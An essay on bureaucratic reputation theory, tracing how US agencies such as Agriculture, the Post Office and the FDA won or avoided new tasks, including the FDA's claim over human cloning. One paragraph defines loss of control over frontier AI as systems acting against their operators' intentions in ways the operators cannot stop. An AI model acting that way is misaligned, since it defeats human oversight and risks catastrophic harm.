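# How reputation shapes which tasks government agencies claim or avoid, and what this predicts for frontier AI

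## What an agency's reputation is and why it matters for the agency's tasks

Bureaucratic reputation theory is a body of work in political science and public administration that explains what government agencies do by what others believe about them, including legislators, companies, scientists, journalists and the general public. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, laid the foundations in a history of American federal departments, and Moshe Maor of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem has done much to extend it. One use of the theory is to explain how governments divide up new work, including why one agency seeks responsibility for a new danger while another avoids it.

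Government agencies sometimes seek new tasks and sometimes try to give them up. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter 2001) describes how officials of the US Department of Agriculture campaigned for control of the national forests and for a federal food and drug law, and won both over the opposition of the Speaker of the House. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which regulated the railways, tried to give up a task. A 1920 law required it to draw up a national plan for merging railway companies. The commission started work in May 1920 but adopted no plan until 1929, and every year from 1926 to 1928 it asked Congress to take the job away. It had the legal authority it needed, and an earlier law had doubled its size. Its requests show that bureaucrats do not simply take whatever power they are offered.

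### Agencies, jurisdictions and autonomy

"Agency" has a broad meaning in this literature. *Missing Areas in the Bureaucratic Reputation Framework* (Maor, 2016) uses it for government authorities in general, so it covers cabinet departments, the bureaus inside them, and independent commissions like the ICC.

An agency's jurisdiction is the set of problems it is responsible for and has authority over, though an agency may have to answer for a problem it has no power to act on. Statutes fix much of a jurisdiction, but they rarely settle who should handle a danger that nobody foresaw when the legislature passed them. In such cases an agency can make a jurisdictional claim, which is a public statement that a problem falls under its authority. Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon point out in *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy* that building a new agency is costly and uncertain, so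 legislators often give a new task to an existing agency, whose officials can influence the terms.

How much influence officials have depends on their agency's autonomy. Carpenter says bureaucratic autonomy exists when officials act on their own wishes, and politicians and organized interests defer to them even though those groups would have preferred a different action or none. Officials have to gain this autonomy through leverage, by making it politically damaging or unattractive for politicians to overrule them.

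Autonomy differs from discretion, which is the leeway that a law grants. Suppose a statute lets an agency set a safety limit anywhere between two values. The agency uses discretion when it picks a value in that range. It has autonomy if its standing leads legislators to widen the range at its request, or to leave in place a limit that most of them dislike. Carpenter, quoted by Caughey and colleagues, says that discretion is part of the contract between politicians and an agency, while autonomy lies outside it. The US Interior Department in the early twentieth century had considerable discretion but hardly any autonomy. According to Carpenter, a 1902 law gave it more than $100 million to spend as it judged best on developing dry land in the West. Within about a decade, its Reclamation Service had squandered the funds and Congress had put every project under outside review.

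Some scholars don't separate autonomy from discretion. Bersch and Fukuyama (2023), in *Defining Bureaucratic Autonomy*, treat autonomy as the degree of discretion that politicians should grant. *Two Faces of Autonomy*, an article from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute on Brazilian officials, splits autonomy into independence from politicians and discretion under laws and rules. Carpenter uses discretion to mean officials' freedom to choose how to do a job they already have, and autonomy to mean having a say in which jobs they get. That usage is more helpful for explaining who takes on a new danger.

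Caughey and colleagues worry that his definition of autonomy includes things that produce autonomy, such as a reputation for unique competence. This is a serious worry because if a good reputation were part of what "autonomy" means, the claim that reputation brings autonomy would be true by definition. It is better to treat reputation as a set of beliefs and autonomy as a pattern of deference, and then look for a link between them. Even then, deference is hard to observe. Congress may leave an agency alone because it does not dare to overrule it or because the agency always does what Congress wants, and the two situations look the same from outside. The informative cases are those in which politicians and officials openly wanted different things.

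### What a reputation consists of

In *Reputation and Public Administration* (2011), Carpenter and fellow political scientist George Krause give the standard definition of an organization's reputation as a set of beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission, held by a network of audiences. An audience is any group that watches and judges the agency. Maor reports that scholars do not dispute this definition, which is unusual in a field where they still argue about autonomy.

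A reputation is therefore what other people believe about an agency, and it can be better or worse than the agency deserves. It is still tied to the facts, since the agencies with strong reputations in Carpenter's history also had more talent, cohesion and efficiency than the others. He adds that a reputation must meet two conditions before politicians will defer to it. The first is reputational uniqueness, the belief that the agency does something no other body can do. If a politician who dislikes an agency's plan can easily find another supplier, the agency has no leverage. The second is support from many different sources, so that the agency does not depend on a single party, region or industry.

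Carpenter and Krause sort the beliefs into four dimensions, which Rimkutė (2022), in *Reputation and bureaucratic politics*, sets out at length.

*Performative reputation* concerns whether the agency does its job. Audiences look for competent and perhaps efficient work, and they also expect a regulator to be vigorous enough to make companies obey. The US Post Office depended on this reputation when it wanted to offer savings accounts and parcel delivery. According to Carpenter, Congress resisted in the early 1890s, citing the department's large operating deficit. Support for the new services grew as postal officials reduced the deficit and strengthened their ties with the press, farmers and business.

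*Moral reputation* concerns whether the agency protects people and shows compassion for those its decisions hurt. The Post Office needed a moral reputation too. It policed the mails for pornography and lottery tickets, and moral reformers valued it as a guardian of the family. A different public might have seen the same work as censorship, so an agency's moral standing depends a good deal on who is judging.

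*Procedural reputation* is about whether the agency follows the rules and makes decisions fairly. It becomes more prominent when people distrust a decision. During the European dispute over whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer, an official of the European Chemicals Agency told Rimkutė that staff had worked much harder than usual to answer every question and be open about the process.

*Technical reputation* is the belief that the agency has the necessary skill: sound methods, good evidence and expert staff. It is separate from results. NASA's engineers could keep the respect of other engineers after a failed launch, though the failure would still hurt the agency's reputation with the legislators who fund launches. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on risks in food, relies heavily on its technical reputation. At the height of the glyphosate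 dispute, its director, Bernhard Url, wrote that representing people's values was the responsibility of politicians, not of bodies like his. In effect, he was declining a task. His statement alone doesn't show whether he did so to protect EFSA's scientific standing, because he was reading its legal mandate correctly, or both.

An agency can rarely do well on all four dimensions at once. Careful testing and full consultation take time, and people waiting for a decision may see the delay as failure. Strict adherence to rules leaves less room for compassion in a hard case. Maor asks whether audiences also trade one dimension against another. For example, some people might think less of an agency's morality on learning that it is very effective at deporting illegal immigrants. Rimkutė says researchers also know little about which dimensions agencies put first, though they have found, for instance,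 that EU agencies stress technical and performative qualities and have come to emphasize a wider range over time.

As Maor notes, an agency's strong reputation is for something specific, such as protecting public health, rather than general. An unfamiliar danger may call for qualities that nobody associates with the agency, in which case its reputation gives audiences little reason to trust it with the work.

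### How audiences see an agency

Most outsiders don't watch an agency at work. According to Maor, their beliefs about it rest largely on inference, assumption and feeling. They rely on the media and specialist organizations for information, and they tend to see what they already expect. Their attention also varies with their interests, so an environmental group will notice and remember much more about an environmental regulator than an education lobby will. People often see the agency's head as representing the whole organization.

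This last habit is one reason agencies look more unified than they are. In *Science and Politics at the FDA* (2010), an interview in Pharmaceutical Executive, Carpenter says people commonly mistake the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a monolith, when its staff disagree sharply about both process and outcomes. The theory's own vocabulary can also hide this kind of disagreement. Saying that an agency "wants" a task is shorthand for saying that some of its officials want it, though others may not, and that those with the authority to speak for the agency have prevailed or have not yet faced a challenge.

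Audiences also want different things. When the Post Office proposed savings accounts, welfare reformers, journalists and farmers' organizations backed the plan while the bankers' associations fought it, and no version was likely to please both sides. Carpenter attributes the department's success to the breadth of its coalition. Agencies can soften such conflicts by presenting themselves differently to different audiences. *Reputation and Power* (Carpenter 2007) describes the FDA as having a warm image among the public as a protector of patients and a fiercer one among drug companies as a police officer. This approach has limits because drug companies also see the agency's public image in the newspapers.

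Officials have to choose which audiences to satisfy. Carpenter advises anyone trying to explain a regulator's behaviour to "look at the audience, and look at the threats." A reputational threat is an event or criticism that could lower an audience's opinion of the agency, and Rimkutė's review of the research finds that officials attend most closely to threats that touch a known weak spot. They do not always favour the politicians who are formally in charge. Krause and Kevin Corder studied the economic forecasts of US executive agencies. In Rimkutė's summary, stable agencies with a reputation for competence to protect tended to resist political pressure, while less stable ones were more likely to adjust their figures.

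Maor cites a finding by the political scientist David Lewis that 62% of the US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 no longer existed by the end of that period, and takes this as a reason for officials to watch their reputations closely. It is a reason, but Lewis also found that political turnover was a primary cause of termination, so an agency with an excellent reputation among its old supporters may still be abolished when their opponents take office.

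### The theory in its simplest form

Officials need the good opinion of their audiences because deference and resources depend on it. Audiences form that opinion from the little they can see, and how an agency handles its tasks is among the more visible things about it. A new task therefore tests the agency in public, and officials sometimes have a say in whether to take it on. When they do, we can expect them to seek tasks that would show their competence, especially competence that no other body has, and to avoid tasks that would expose a weakness.

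Carpenter says something close to this in the Pharmaceutical Executive interview. He calls it a myth that the FDA is power-hungry. He says its officials usually want authority when they think they can use it for public health, and that they debate among themselves which course of action would be credible.

The ICC's request to Congress fits the prediction but is weak evidence for the part about reputation. The commission was failing at railway planning, and officials who did not care what anyone thought of them might also have wanted to give up a job they could not do. It would be more informative to find an agency that refused a job it could have done tolerably well because any failure would be conspicuous, or one that claimed a job it lacked the skill to do. The second case would count against the simple form of the theory.

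The simple form also leaves out some complications. Officials often cannot know whether they would succeed at a task. An agency that avoids a task may still get part of the blame after a disaster. And a legislature can impose a task regardless of what officials want, as Congress did with the railway plan.

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, combines these difficulties. One concern about these models is catastrophic risk, the chance of harm too large for a society to readily absorb or reverse, such as mass deaths. One way this could happen is through loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot stop them. No agency can yet show that it could prevent such a catastrophe, so none has the proven competence that would make the task attractive to claim, according to the simple form of the theory.

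## How a reputation wins an agency new tasks

Carpenter's history, *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, traces how officials won new work for their agencies, which had to build their reputations first. According to *Rural Free Delivery* (Wells, 2025), the US Post Office ran million-dollar deficits every year in the 1880s and had more jobs for party loyalists than all other departments combined. By 1913 it was running savings banks and delivering parcels, and the Department of Agriculture was responsible for the national forests and for food and drug safety.

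### How officials build a reputation

Carpenter credits mid-level agency officials, such as bureau chiefs, with the leading role. Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron?* (2012) summarizes the finding that the new policies came from bureau chiefs rather than interest groups or political leaders, and that the chiefs often succeeded even though Congress was indifferent or hostile.

The process started with able staff. The Pendleton Act of 1883 had begun to replace party appointments with hiring on merit, but Carpenter argues this reform cannot explain what followed. Interest groups could still influence an agency through the politicians at its head. Officials with a shared sense of purpose emerged in only some agencies, often because a bureau recruited through its own networks.

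These officials then used their limited discretion to start small experimental programmes. A small trial costs little and gives officials results to show people. They publicized the results and built ties with groups that had little to do with one another, including professional bodies, farmers' organizations, women's clubs and moral reformers.

Bertelli and Busuioc (2020), in *Reputation‐Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power*, quote Carpenter's two reasons why politicians defer to an agency whose goals they do not share. Refusing the agency may forfeit benefits that the public credits to its abilities, or the agency may be able to build a coalition that makes resistance politically damaging.

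Legislators tend to give new tasks to existing agencies, which also helps an agency with a good record. When Congress delegated authority between 1947 and 1992, it chose an existing agency 79% of the time, according to a count by David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran cited in *The Political Foundations of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter 2001).

### The national forests and the food and drug law

In the early 1900s the Interior Department held the country's forest reserves, and Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester at the Department of Agriculture, wanted them transferred to his bureau. He planned to charge for their use and to restrict grazing. Joseph Cannon, who became the Republican Speaker of the House, opposed the transfer and in 1903 denounced Pinchot's bureau on the House floor as a fraud.

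Pinchot publicized his bureau's work heavily and drew on friends in scientific and professional circles, until much of the press believed that his staff knew more about forestry than anyone else. He also assembled what Carpenter calls a coalition of groups with little in common, including the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Sierra Club, the National Board of Trade and western ranchers' organizations. Some members of the House Public Lands Committee who had voted with Cannon two years earlier changed sides, and in 1905 Congress approved the transfer.

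Pinchot then imposed fees on logging, mining and ranching that the 1905 law had not provided for. Cannon's allies complained bitterly, but Congress did little. The reputation that had won the bureau control of the forests now protected Pinchot's decisions about how to run them. The bureau, by then called the Forest Service, was mailing more than nine million circulars a year, and one politician grumbled that Pinchot told the people what to want and left Congress to follow.

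Harvey Wiley, who headed the Chemistry Bureau in the same department, took longer. He campaigned for about twenty years for a national law against adulterated food and medicine, and Republican Congresses voted his bill down in the late 1890s and again in the early 1900s. Wiley and his staff sent Congress data from their studies and lectured around the country, and by 1905 he was a household name. More than a hundred organizations backed him, including the American Medical Association, the Women's Christian Temperance Union, the Grange (a farmers' organization), and an association of state food and drug chemists. Wiley and his colleagues wrote the act that Congress passed in 1906. Afterwards the same groups defeated attempts to narrow the department's powers under it.

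The two campaigns are good evidence for the theory because powerful politicians openly wanted the opposite result. The evidence is imperfect because both men had outside help. President Theodore Roosevelt favoured the forest transfer, and Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* turned readers against the meat industry a few months before the food and drug law passed. Congress might have acted on food safety in 1906 without Wiley's campaign, but it is less likely that Congress would have given the job to his bureau or let him draft the terms.

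### The Post Office and the Interior Department

The Post Office gained tasks in several unrelated fields. Its officials pushed for the laws of 1873 and 1890 under which it policed pornography and lotteries. After the financial panic of 1907, they promoted postal savings accounts as a way to encourage thrift among poorer people, and they courted European immigrants, many of whom distrusted private banks. Congress approved the accounts in 1910.

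Parcel delivery followed in 1912, after a long fight with retailers. Their associations, Wells recounts, argued that the department was ill-equipped to carry packages and would increase its deficit. That argument became much weaker in 1911, when the deficit disappeared. Carpenter attributes the improvement mostly to inspectors who closed surplus post offices and cut the number of carriers in cities. Free mail delivery to farms, the department's best-known recent innovation, was expensive to run and probably increased the deficit for a time. Outsiders saw that the department now covered its costs, but few would have known which part of it was responsible.

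Carpenter judges the Interior Department perhaps the feeblest agency in American government before the 1930s, though it seemed to have better prospects. It controlled vast public lands, distributed billions of dollars in pensions to Civil War veterans, and had policies that benefited men and women in every class and every state. But on pensions it did what congressional Republicans and the main veterans' organization wanted, and its own proposals to centralize the pension system got no response. Its greatest embarrassment was losing the forests to Pinchot.

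The Interior Department shows that an agency can serve many people without gaining broad support. Veterans had reason to thank the politicians who voted for their pensions, but little reason to defend the department that mailed the payments. Sending out payments also didn't require an ability that people associated only with Interior.

Its failure helps explain why Carpenter requires both uniqueness and support from many sides. If only one bureau can do a job well but all its supporters belong to one party, the other party can take power, cut the bureau's budget and accept worse service. If an agency has broad support but others could do its work equally well, legislators can satisfy its supporters by giving the work to someone else. Pinchot faced this second problem in reverse. Interior already managed the forests and Congress could have left them there, so his supporters had to believe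 his foresters would do the job better.

He chose his three departments partly to test other explanations. Size does not explain the outcomes, because Agriculture was among the smallest departments and the Post Office was huge, yet both did well. Scientific skill doesn't either, since Agriculture was the government's leading scientific agency while postal officials had few scientific credentials. A rural following was not enough, because Interior had one and did not do well. The comparison rules out these simple explanations, but the departments differed in too many ways for it to isolate the effect of reputation.

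### Who created rural free delivery?

The most detailed dispute about Carpenter's history concerns rural mail delivery. In 1890 about 65% of Americans lived in the countryside and had to travel to a post office or pay a courier to get their letters. Most rural post offices were in general stores, whose owners held the job of postmaster through the local member of Congress. There were about 77,000 of these postmasters. Rural free delivery, which brought mail to the farm, threatened their income and a valuable source of party patronage.

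In *State Building through Reputation Building*, Carpenter (2000) attributes the service to postal officials. John Wanamaker, a department-store owner who became postmaster general in 1889, ran a trial with $10,000 from Congress and urged farmers to petition for more. By April 1892, he reported, revenue had risen at 40 of the 46 post offices in the trial. He asked for $6 million to expand the trial but received another $10,000. His successor, Wilson Bissell, opposed the programme, but a postal official named August Machen kept small trials going after Bissell left.

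Wells describes the decisive trial in 1899, when the department closed 63 of the 94 post offices in Carroll County, Maryland, and replaced them and the private couriers with 26 letter carriers and four postal wagons. Postal revenue in the county rose 23% over the year, and the net cost was $236. Congress made the service permanent in 1902, and by 1908 it had 39,277 routes.

The political scientist Samuel Kernell disputed this account in 2001, arguing that Congress drove the programme to win votes. Farmers' groups had been asking for rural delivery before Wanamaker took it up, and his request for money failed because the Democrats had won the House and saw no reason to help a prominent Republican. Congress then voted $10,000, $20,000 and finally $40,000 for rural trials, while two successive postmasters general stalled.

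Expansion came after 1896, when Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Kernell says members of Congress loved the department's procedure. Farmers who wanted a route petitioned their representative, who could take credit if they got it, while the department took the blame for rejected petitions and closed post offices. The routes also went where Republicans needed votes. In an earlier study with Michael McDonald, which Wells summarizes, Kernell found that new Republican members who had beaten a sitting Democrat in 1898 received 11 times as many routes as new Democrats who had beaten a sitting Republican. Kernell concluded that the department had little or no autonomy and that Congress was delegating work to officials who would do what it wanted.

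In his reply, Carpenter corrects the chronology. Wanamaker's appeal in 1891 set off the farmers' petitions, and they surged in 1898 after Machen and a colleague made a petition the condition for getting a route, so Congress was not merely answering a steady stream of requests. The House gave Wanamaker $10,000, a sum he had not specifically asked for, and he asked for millions once he had results. In Carpenter's account, Bissell thought the programme a waste of time because Congress kept refusing to fund it properly.

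The reply shows that postal officials did much to create the public demand, but not that they made Congress accept something it disliked, which Carpenter's definition of autonomy requires. Congress won when it disagreed with Wanamaker, and the Republicans in charge wanted the service to spread when it did. Carpenter himself says in his notes that appropriations levelled off after 1908 because Republicans had all the routes they wanted.

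Kernell still accepts that the Post Office became much more professional in the 1890s, and that Congress might otherwise have thought it risky to give it such a complicated service. The trials, especially the one in Carroll County, gave politicians evidence that the department could do the job. A good record can therefore win an agency new work by making friendly politicians confident enough to agree, as well as by making refusal politically damaging for hostile ones, as in Pinchot's case. The first is probably more common, but it makes the influence of reputation harder to separate from that of competence.

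### Thalidomide and the power to keep drugs off the market

Carpenter's later book, *Reputation and Power* (2010), follows drug regulation from its early days under Wiley's law to the modern FDA. Since 1938, companies have had to submit a new drug to the FDA before selling it, whereas most regulators act after a product has gone on sale, by fining the maker or seizing the goods. The power to keep a drug off the market gives the FDA a great deal of influence for its size. Companies design their research to satisfy the agency, and foreign companies do the same because the American market is the world's most profitable.

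The FDA's reputation as a gatekeeper owes much to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the agency who refused to approve the sedative thalidomide for sale in the United States. Thousands of babies were born with severe birth defects in Europe and Australia, where doctors could prescribe it. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette, in *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), that Kelsey's refusal was the most vivid event in building the FDA's reputation. In 1962 Congress amended the drug law to require companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to give the FDA more control over tests on patients.

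Thalidomide was a rare case in which the public could see a disaster that a regulator had prevented. Usually when an agency blocks a dangerous product, nobody can tell whether the product would have done harm. But thalidomide was sold in comparable countries, so Americans could see what they had escaped. An agency that prevents an equally serious disaster everywhere at once has no such comparison, and may get much less credit.

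According to Jotwell's review of the book, Carpenter holds that Kelsey's scientific rigour and tenacity were not unique at the FDA. If so, another reviewer might also have refused to approve thalidomide, and the episode showed audiences, in a single dramatic event, an ability the agency already had.

Carpenter's draft introduction to the book describes how the FDA's reputation and authority then reinforced each other. Companies and doctors took its informal signals seriously because they feared its veto, and regulators in dozens of countries modelled themselves on it. The FDA could get its way in many matters without a formal order.

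The same reputation became a burden. Richard Bensel, a historian of American politics quoted on the Carpenter book's page, says this reputation gave the FDA autonomy and then took it away by raising expectations ever higher. People who believe that an agency always catches dangerous drugs will be especially angry when it misses one. Bertelli and Busuioc cite Carpenter's finding that concern for reputation also makes the FDA's decisions hard to reverse, because withdrawing a drug invites people to ask why the agency approved it. They also quote John Ferejohn, who says the agency's routines make it hard for staff to recognize a catastrophe after approving a drug.

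### Do regulators protect a reputation or a budget?

Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA for 15 years, admired the book's history but doubted its account of what motivates regulators. In *Drug Kingpin*, his review for Issues in Science and Technology, he says much of what he saw served bureaucratic self-interest, with officials favouring policies that brought new responsibilities, bigger budgets and larger staffs, whether or not patients benefited.

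He also stresses that regulators are more likely to be blamed for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one. Journalists and Congress will notice a harmful approval, and the error may end someone's career, but patients may die waiting for a useful drug without anyone connecting their deaths to the delay. Regulators therefore lean towards delay or refusal.

This second point fits reputation theory well, and Miller restates it in Carpenter's terms. It also fits the FDA's reluctance to withdraw drugs. Rejecting a good drug rarely exposes an error, but withdrawing an approved one does so at once, so concern for reputation can make officials slow both to approve drugs and to withdraw them. The claim about budgets is a more serious challenge to the theory, because an agency that mainly wants to grow should accept any task that comes with money and staff, even one it is likely to do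 badly. The Interstate Commerce Commission's attempts to give up railway planning are evidence against that as a general rule, but Miller's experience suggests that growth mattered to at least some FDA officials. Often both motives would lead an agency to the same choice, and an outsider can't tell them apart.

Miller also questions whether the FDA's abilities were unique. Between 1992 and 1994 the FDA paid Mitre, a non-profit technical consultancy, to review five supplements to drug applications, and compared its recommendations with those of FDA staff. They matched in all five cases, and each Mitre review took two to four months and cost $20,000 to $70,000. Five supplements are too few to show that an outsider could assess entirely new drugs, and the FDA kept the final decision. Still, the trial suggests that the FDA was irreplaceable partly because the public trusted its verdict, and not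 only because it could do something nobody else could.

Miller and Carpenter disagree about why the FDA's standing declined. Carpenter points to conservative politics and to criticism that the agency had become too close to industry. Miller thinks it had become too cautious, and cites longer trials and the sharply rising cost of bringing a drug to market. They may be describing the opinions of different audiences. Miller also says the agency's powers had grown, since it could now dictate the wording of drug labels and demand further studies after approval. This shows that Congress can add to an agency's formal powers while its reputation is falling, so reputation cannot be the only reason agencies receive new authority.

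### Authority without democratic control

Bertelli and Busuioc accept that a good reputation gives an agency power, but object to the consequences. Elected politicians control agencies partly by setting rules in advance and partly by checking what officials have done. A strong reputation weakens both. It is safer for a legislator to leave an admired agency alone, because attacking it may anger its supporters and gain nothing. Legislators also rely on complaints to know where to look for problems, and the people who would normally complain are the agency's supporters.

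This matters more because agencies don't always deserve their reputations. Bertelli and Busuioc give the example of the Financial Services Authority, which regulated British banks before the 2008 financial crisis. Governments and regulators abroad admired its light approach. The crisis showed how badly it had underestimated the risks, and the British government later abolished it. Until a crisis tests it, a weak bank regulator can look much like a good one. The case qualifies Carpenter's claim that strong reputations rest on real ability. The link between the two is probably weakest when an agency guards against rare dangers.

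Their other complaint is that an agency's supporters may not represent the public: "A diverse audience does not a representative audience make." The Post Office's campaign against pornography is an example, though not one they use. Prohibitionists, wealthy members of anti-vice societies and doctors opposed to abortion all backed its chief enforcer, Anthony Comstock. This varied coalition did not include people who thought that adults should choose their own reading.

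The same case shows that autonomy can also protect against partisan use of an agency's powers. After 1905 Roosevelt and Republicans in Congress tried to turn Comstock's policing against their political opponents, and, according to Carpenter, postal officials refused. In a passage that Kling quotes in *Steve Teles Defends Technocrats*, the political scientist Steven Teles argues more broadly that when an agency responds closely to politicians, well-organized interests gain more chances to influence it. A more independent agency, he argues, may be better at carrying out laws that politicians passed while the public was paying attention. Bertelli and Busuioc grant that reputation can produce good policy, but ask that people weigh those gains openly against the loss of control.

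### The agencies that Carpenter left out

Carpenter left the military and the State Department out of his 2001 book. The US Constitution gives the president more authority over foreign policy than over domestic affairs, so elected politicians control defence and diplomacy differently, and Carpenter considered the autonomy of those agencies an altogether different matter. The structure of the armed forces also changed too much between the Civil War and the 1930s for him to study them as a single department. Limiting the book to domestic agencies made it easier to compare similar agencies.

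The choice limits what his cases can establish. Pinchot beat the Speaker of the House by winning over the Speaker's colleagues, which worked because many legislators shared the decision. An officer who disagrees with the president about a military matter has fewer ways to get around him. In the draft introduction to the FDA book, Carpenter says that the politics of reputation is also at work in military, security and policing agencies. These agencies surely care about their reputations, but his forestry and postal cases cannot show whether a good reputation would let them defy a president.

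## What makes an agency claim a new technology

Pinchot and Wiley spent years persuading Congress to pass new laws, but an agency can sometimes take on a new task much faster by announcing that an existing law covers a technology nobody had heard of when Congress passed it. In *Organizational reputation and jurisdictional claims*, Maor (2010) argues that a regulator is most likely to claim a novel technology when its reputation is at stake. This tends to happen when the regulator receives new information about how serious the technology's harm could be, or when a rival regulator either tries to formalize its own authority over the technology or fails to do so despite being officially required to.

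Maor calls this a verbal model, meaning that it describes in words, without numbers, what makes a claim more likely. His evidence is the history of the FDA's claims over four technologies: gene therapy, complex diagnostic tests that laboratories develop themselves, human tissue transplants, and human cloning.

### News of serious harm

An agency has good reasons to stay quiet about an obscure technology. A claim ties up staff, may antagonize the scientists and companies involved, and makes the agency answerable for something that may never leave the laboratory. Staying quiet carries little risk as long as few people expect the agency to act.

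After news of serious harm, such as patient deaths, legislators and journalists will ask who should have prevented it. The FDA is an obvious target because of its reputation as a gatekeeper, so silence is riskier for it than for a regulator the public has barely heard of. Officials who speak up before a disaster can at least show that they recognized the problem.

In Maor's model, the information has to reach the regulator but may not be public yet. Officials might still speak early in that case, because a later inquiry could reveal what they knew and when.

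The motive behind this kind of claim is hard to infer, because officials who cared only about patients, not their agency's standing, would also want to act on news that a technology was dangerous.

### A rival's move

We can learn more about officials' motives from how they react to a rival regulator. Patients are just as safe if another competent regulator protects them, so purely public-spirited officials might welcome one. Officials guarding a reputation have a reason to object, because a second regulator in the same field makes their agency look less unique.

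Rivalry also explains when officials would speak up. Once a rival's rules are in force, companies learn to follow them and legislators stop seeing a gap. A later claim then looks like duplication, so an agency that wants to regulate the technology has to claim it while the rival is still drafting its rules.

A rival that neglects its duty can also damage an agency's reputation. Most people don't know how statutes divide the work between agencies, so after an accident they may blame the best-known regulator in the field, even if the law gave the job to someone else. The agency again has reason to step in both to protect its reputation and to serve the public, since patients need somebody to fill the gap. In both situations, the agency may also want to grow, as Henry Miller described at the FDA.

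A later dispute, outside Maor's four cases, shows how hard it can be to separate rivalry from other causes. In 2018 the FDA and the Department of Agriculture disagreed over which of them should regulate meat grown from animal cells. *Conflict Over Cell-Based Meat* (2019) attributes the uncertainty to overlapping statutes and to too little guidance in the government's general framework for biotechnology. Each agency had a legal basis for its position, so they might have clashed even if neither had worried about its reputation.

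### Genes, tissues and organs

The FDA claimed authority over gene therapy and human tissue by interpreting laws it already had. In October 1993 it published a notice on how those laws applied to cell and gene therapies. In practice, researchers must file an investigational new drug application before they try such a treatment on people, according to FDA's *Therapeutic Cloning and Genome Modification*. The application sets out the planned study and the safety evidence, and the agency can stop the study if the risk to patients is too great.

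In February 1997, the FDA proposed a plan for regulating tissue that matched the level of control to the risk. It reserved the strictest level, approval before sale, for cells and tissues that had been extensively manipulated, combined with other materials or used for something other than their normal purpose (Price, 1998, *Does the FDA Have Authority to Regulate Human Cloning?*). The final rule followed in January 2001.

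The FDA had been much more cautious about whole organs. In 1983 it told a House subcommittee that it had no authority over organ transplants. The law defines a drug partly as an article intended to affect the structure or function of the body, which arguably includes an organ. *Borrowing Trouble* (Carmody, 2000) reports the FDA's reply that counting organs as drugs would stretch the term beyond its traditional medical meaning, and that its statutes were not meant to deal with the ethics of selling therapeutic products. Fifteen years later the agency claimed authority over human cloning, which fits the same definitions no better than an organ does.

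### Human cloning

In early 1997 a team in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. They had removed the nucleus of an egg, replaced it with genetic material from the adult cell, and implanted the embryo in a surrogate mother. This method, called somatic cell nuclear transfer, could in principle work in humans. Price cites a poll in which 87% of respondents wanted a ban on human cloning. President Clinton stopped federal funding for human cloning that March and asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission for a review. In June the commission called human cloning morally unacceptable and recommended that Congress ban it.

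The FDA claimed nothing during these months. Philip Noguchi, its director for cellular and gene therapies, later said that the agency had been willing to leave the ethical issues to the commission. Seachrist, a reporter for BioWorld, quotes him as saying that Richard Seed's announcement was the signal that nobody could stay neutral any longer.

In January 1998 Seed, a physicist in Chicago, said he planned to clone a human being within two years and open a for-profit clinic for infertile couples. He hoped to raise $2 million, and Clinton's funding ban did not affect him because the money was private. On 11 January Donna Shalala, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes the FDA, called him a "mad scientist" on television and vowed to stop him.

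The next day the FDA's acting commissioner, Michael Friedman, said on a radio talk show in Washington that the FDA believed it had jurisdiction over cloning. He said that a researcher would need to file an investigational application, and that anyone who went ahead without one would be breaking the law. Javitt and Hudson, in *Regulating (for the Benefit of) Future Persons* (2003), identify this interview as the agency's first public claim over cloning.

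The FDA's claim appeared in the Congressional Record on 10 February 1998, in a letter from a deputy commissioner to Senator Edward Kennedy. The deputy commissioner wrote that two existing laws covered attempts to clone a human being, that serious safety questions remained open, and that the agency would permit no attempt until researchers had answered them. The deputy commissioner left aside "the larger question" of whether society should prohibit human cloning altogether.

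The FDA repeated the claim in October 1998 in a letter to the review boards that oversee research on human subjects. It did so again in March 2001 in a letter to the research community and in testimony to a House subcommittee. California Healthline's *FDA Authority to Restrict Cloning Debatable* describes the 2001 letters as a reaction to reports that several groups were about to attempt human cloning.

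### Why the FDA spoke in January 1998

The timing fits Maor's first situation only if "seriousness" includes how likely the harm is. Friedman told reporters that the Scottish team's 277 failures before Dolly interested him more than its success, but scientists had known about those failures for months. In January a named person, Seed, said he would try cloning on humans, but his announcement revealed nothing new about how dangerous cloning was. The 2001 letters followed the same pattern, which makes coincidence less likely.

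Maor's second situation doesn't fit well, because the bioethics commission could only advise, and Congress, though it was considering a ban, is a legislature and not a rival regulator.

Two explanations other than reputation are also possible. Friedman spoke the day after his superior promised on national television to stop Seed, so he may just have been following her lead. Industry also wanted the FDA to act. On 13 January the president of the Biotechnology Industry Organization wrote to Shalala that the FDA could already regulate cloning as a biological product. Price thinks he wrote the letter to avoid a ban from Congress. The two main Republican bills in the Senate would have outlawed any use of the method with human cells, including research on growing skin, kidneys and other organs for patients.

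The FDA made its first claim in a radio interview, found by Javitt and Hudson, one day before this letter, so the letter cannot have prompted it. Price dates the FDA's announcement to a few days after the letter, which makes it look as if the agency adopted the industry's position. The letter may still have encouraged officials to persist, since it showed that the companies they regulated would not fight them.

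The content of the claim fits reputation theory better than its timing does. Officials limited their claim to safety, where people trusted the FDA's technical skill, and declined to judge whether cloning was moral. Carmody objects that they could not separate the two. She argues that the opposition to cloning came from moral fears, not safety concerns, and that by regulating cloning the agency took a side in an ethical dispute that its mission required it to stay out of.

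### Was the cloning claim lawful?

To regulate cloning, the FDA had to show that it involved a drug, a medical device or a biological product, but it never explained in its letters and testimony which part of the process was the regulated product. Carmody describes problems with all three categories. If creating an embryo counts as using a drug, the FDA might have to approve every creation of human life. The definition of a device seems to cover manufactured articles. A biological product must help to prevent, treat or cure a disease or injury, and cloning a person does none of these. According to California Healthline, the FDA responded to this last point by saying that cloned embryos were products for treating infertility.

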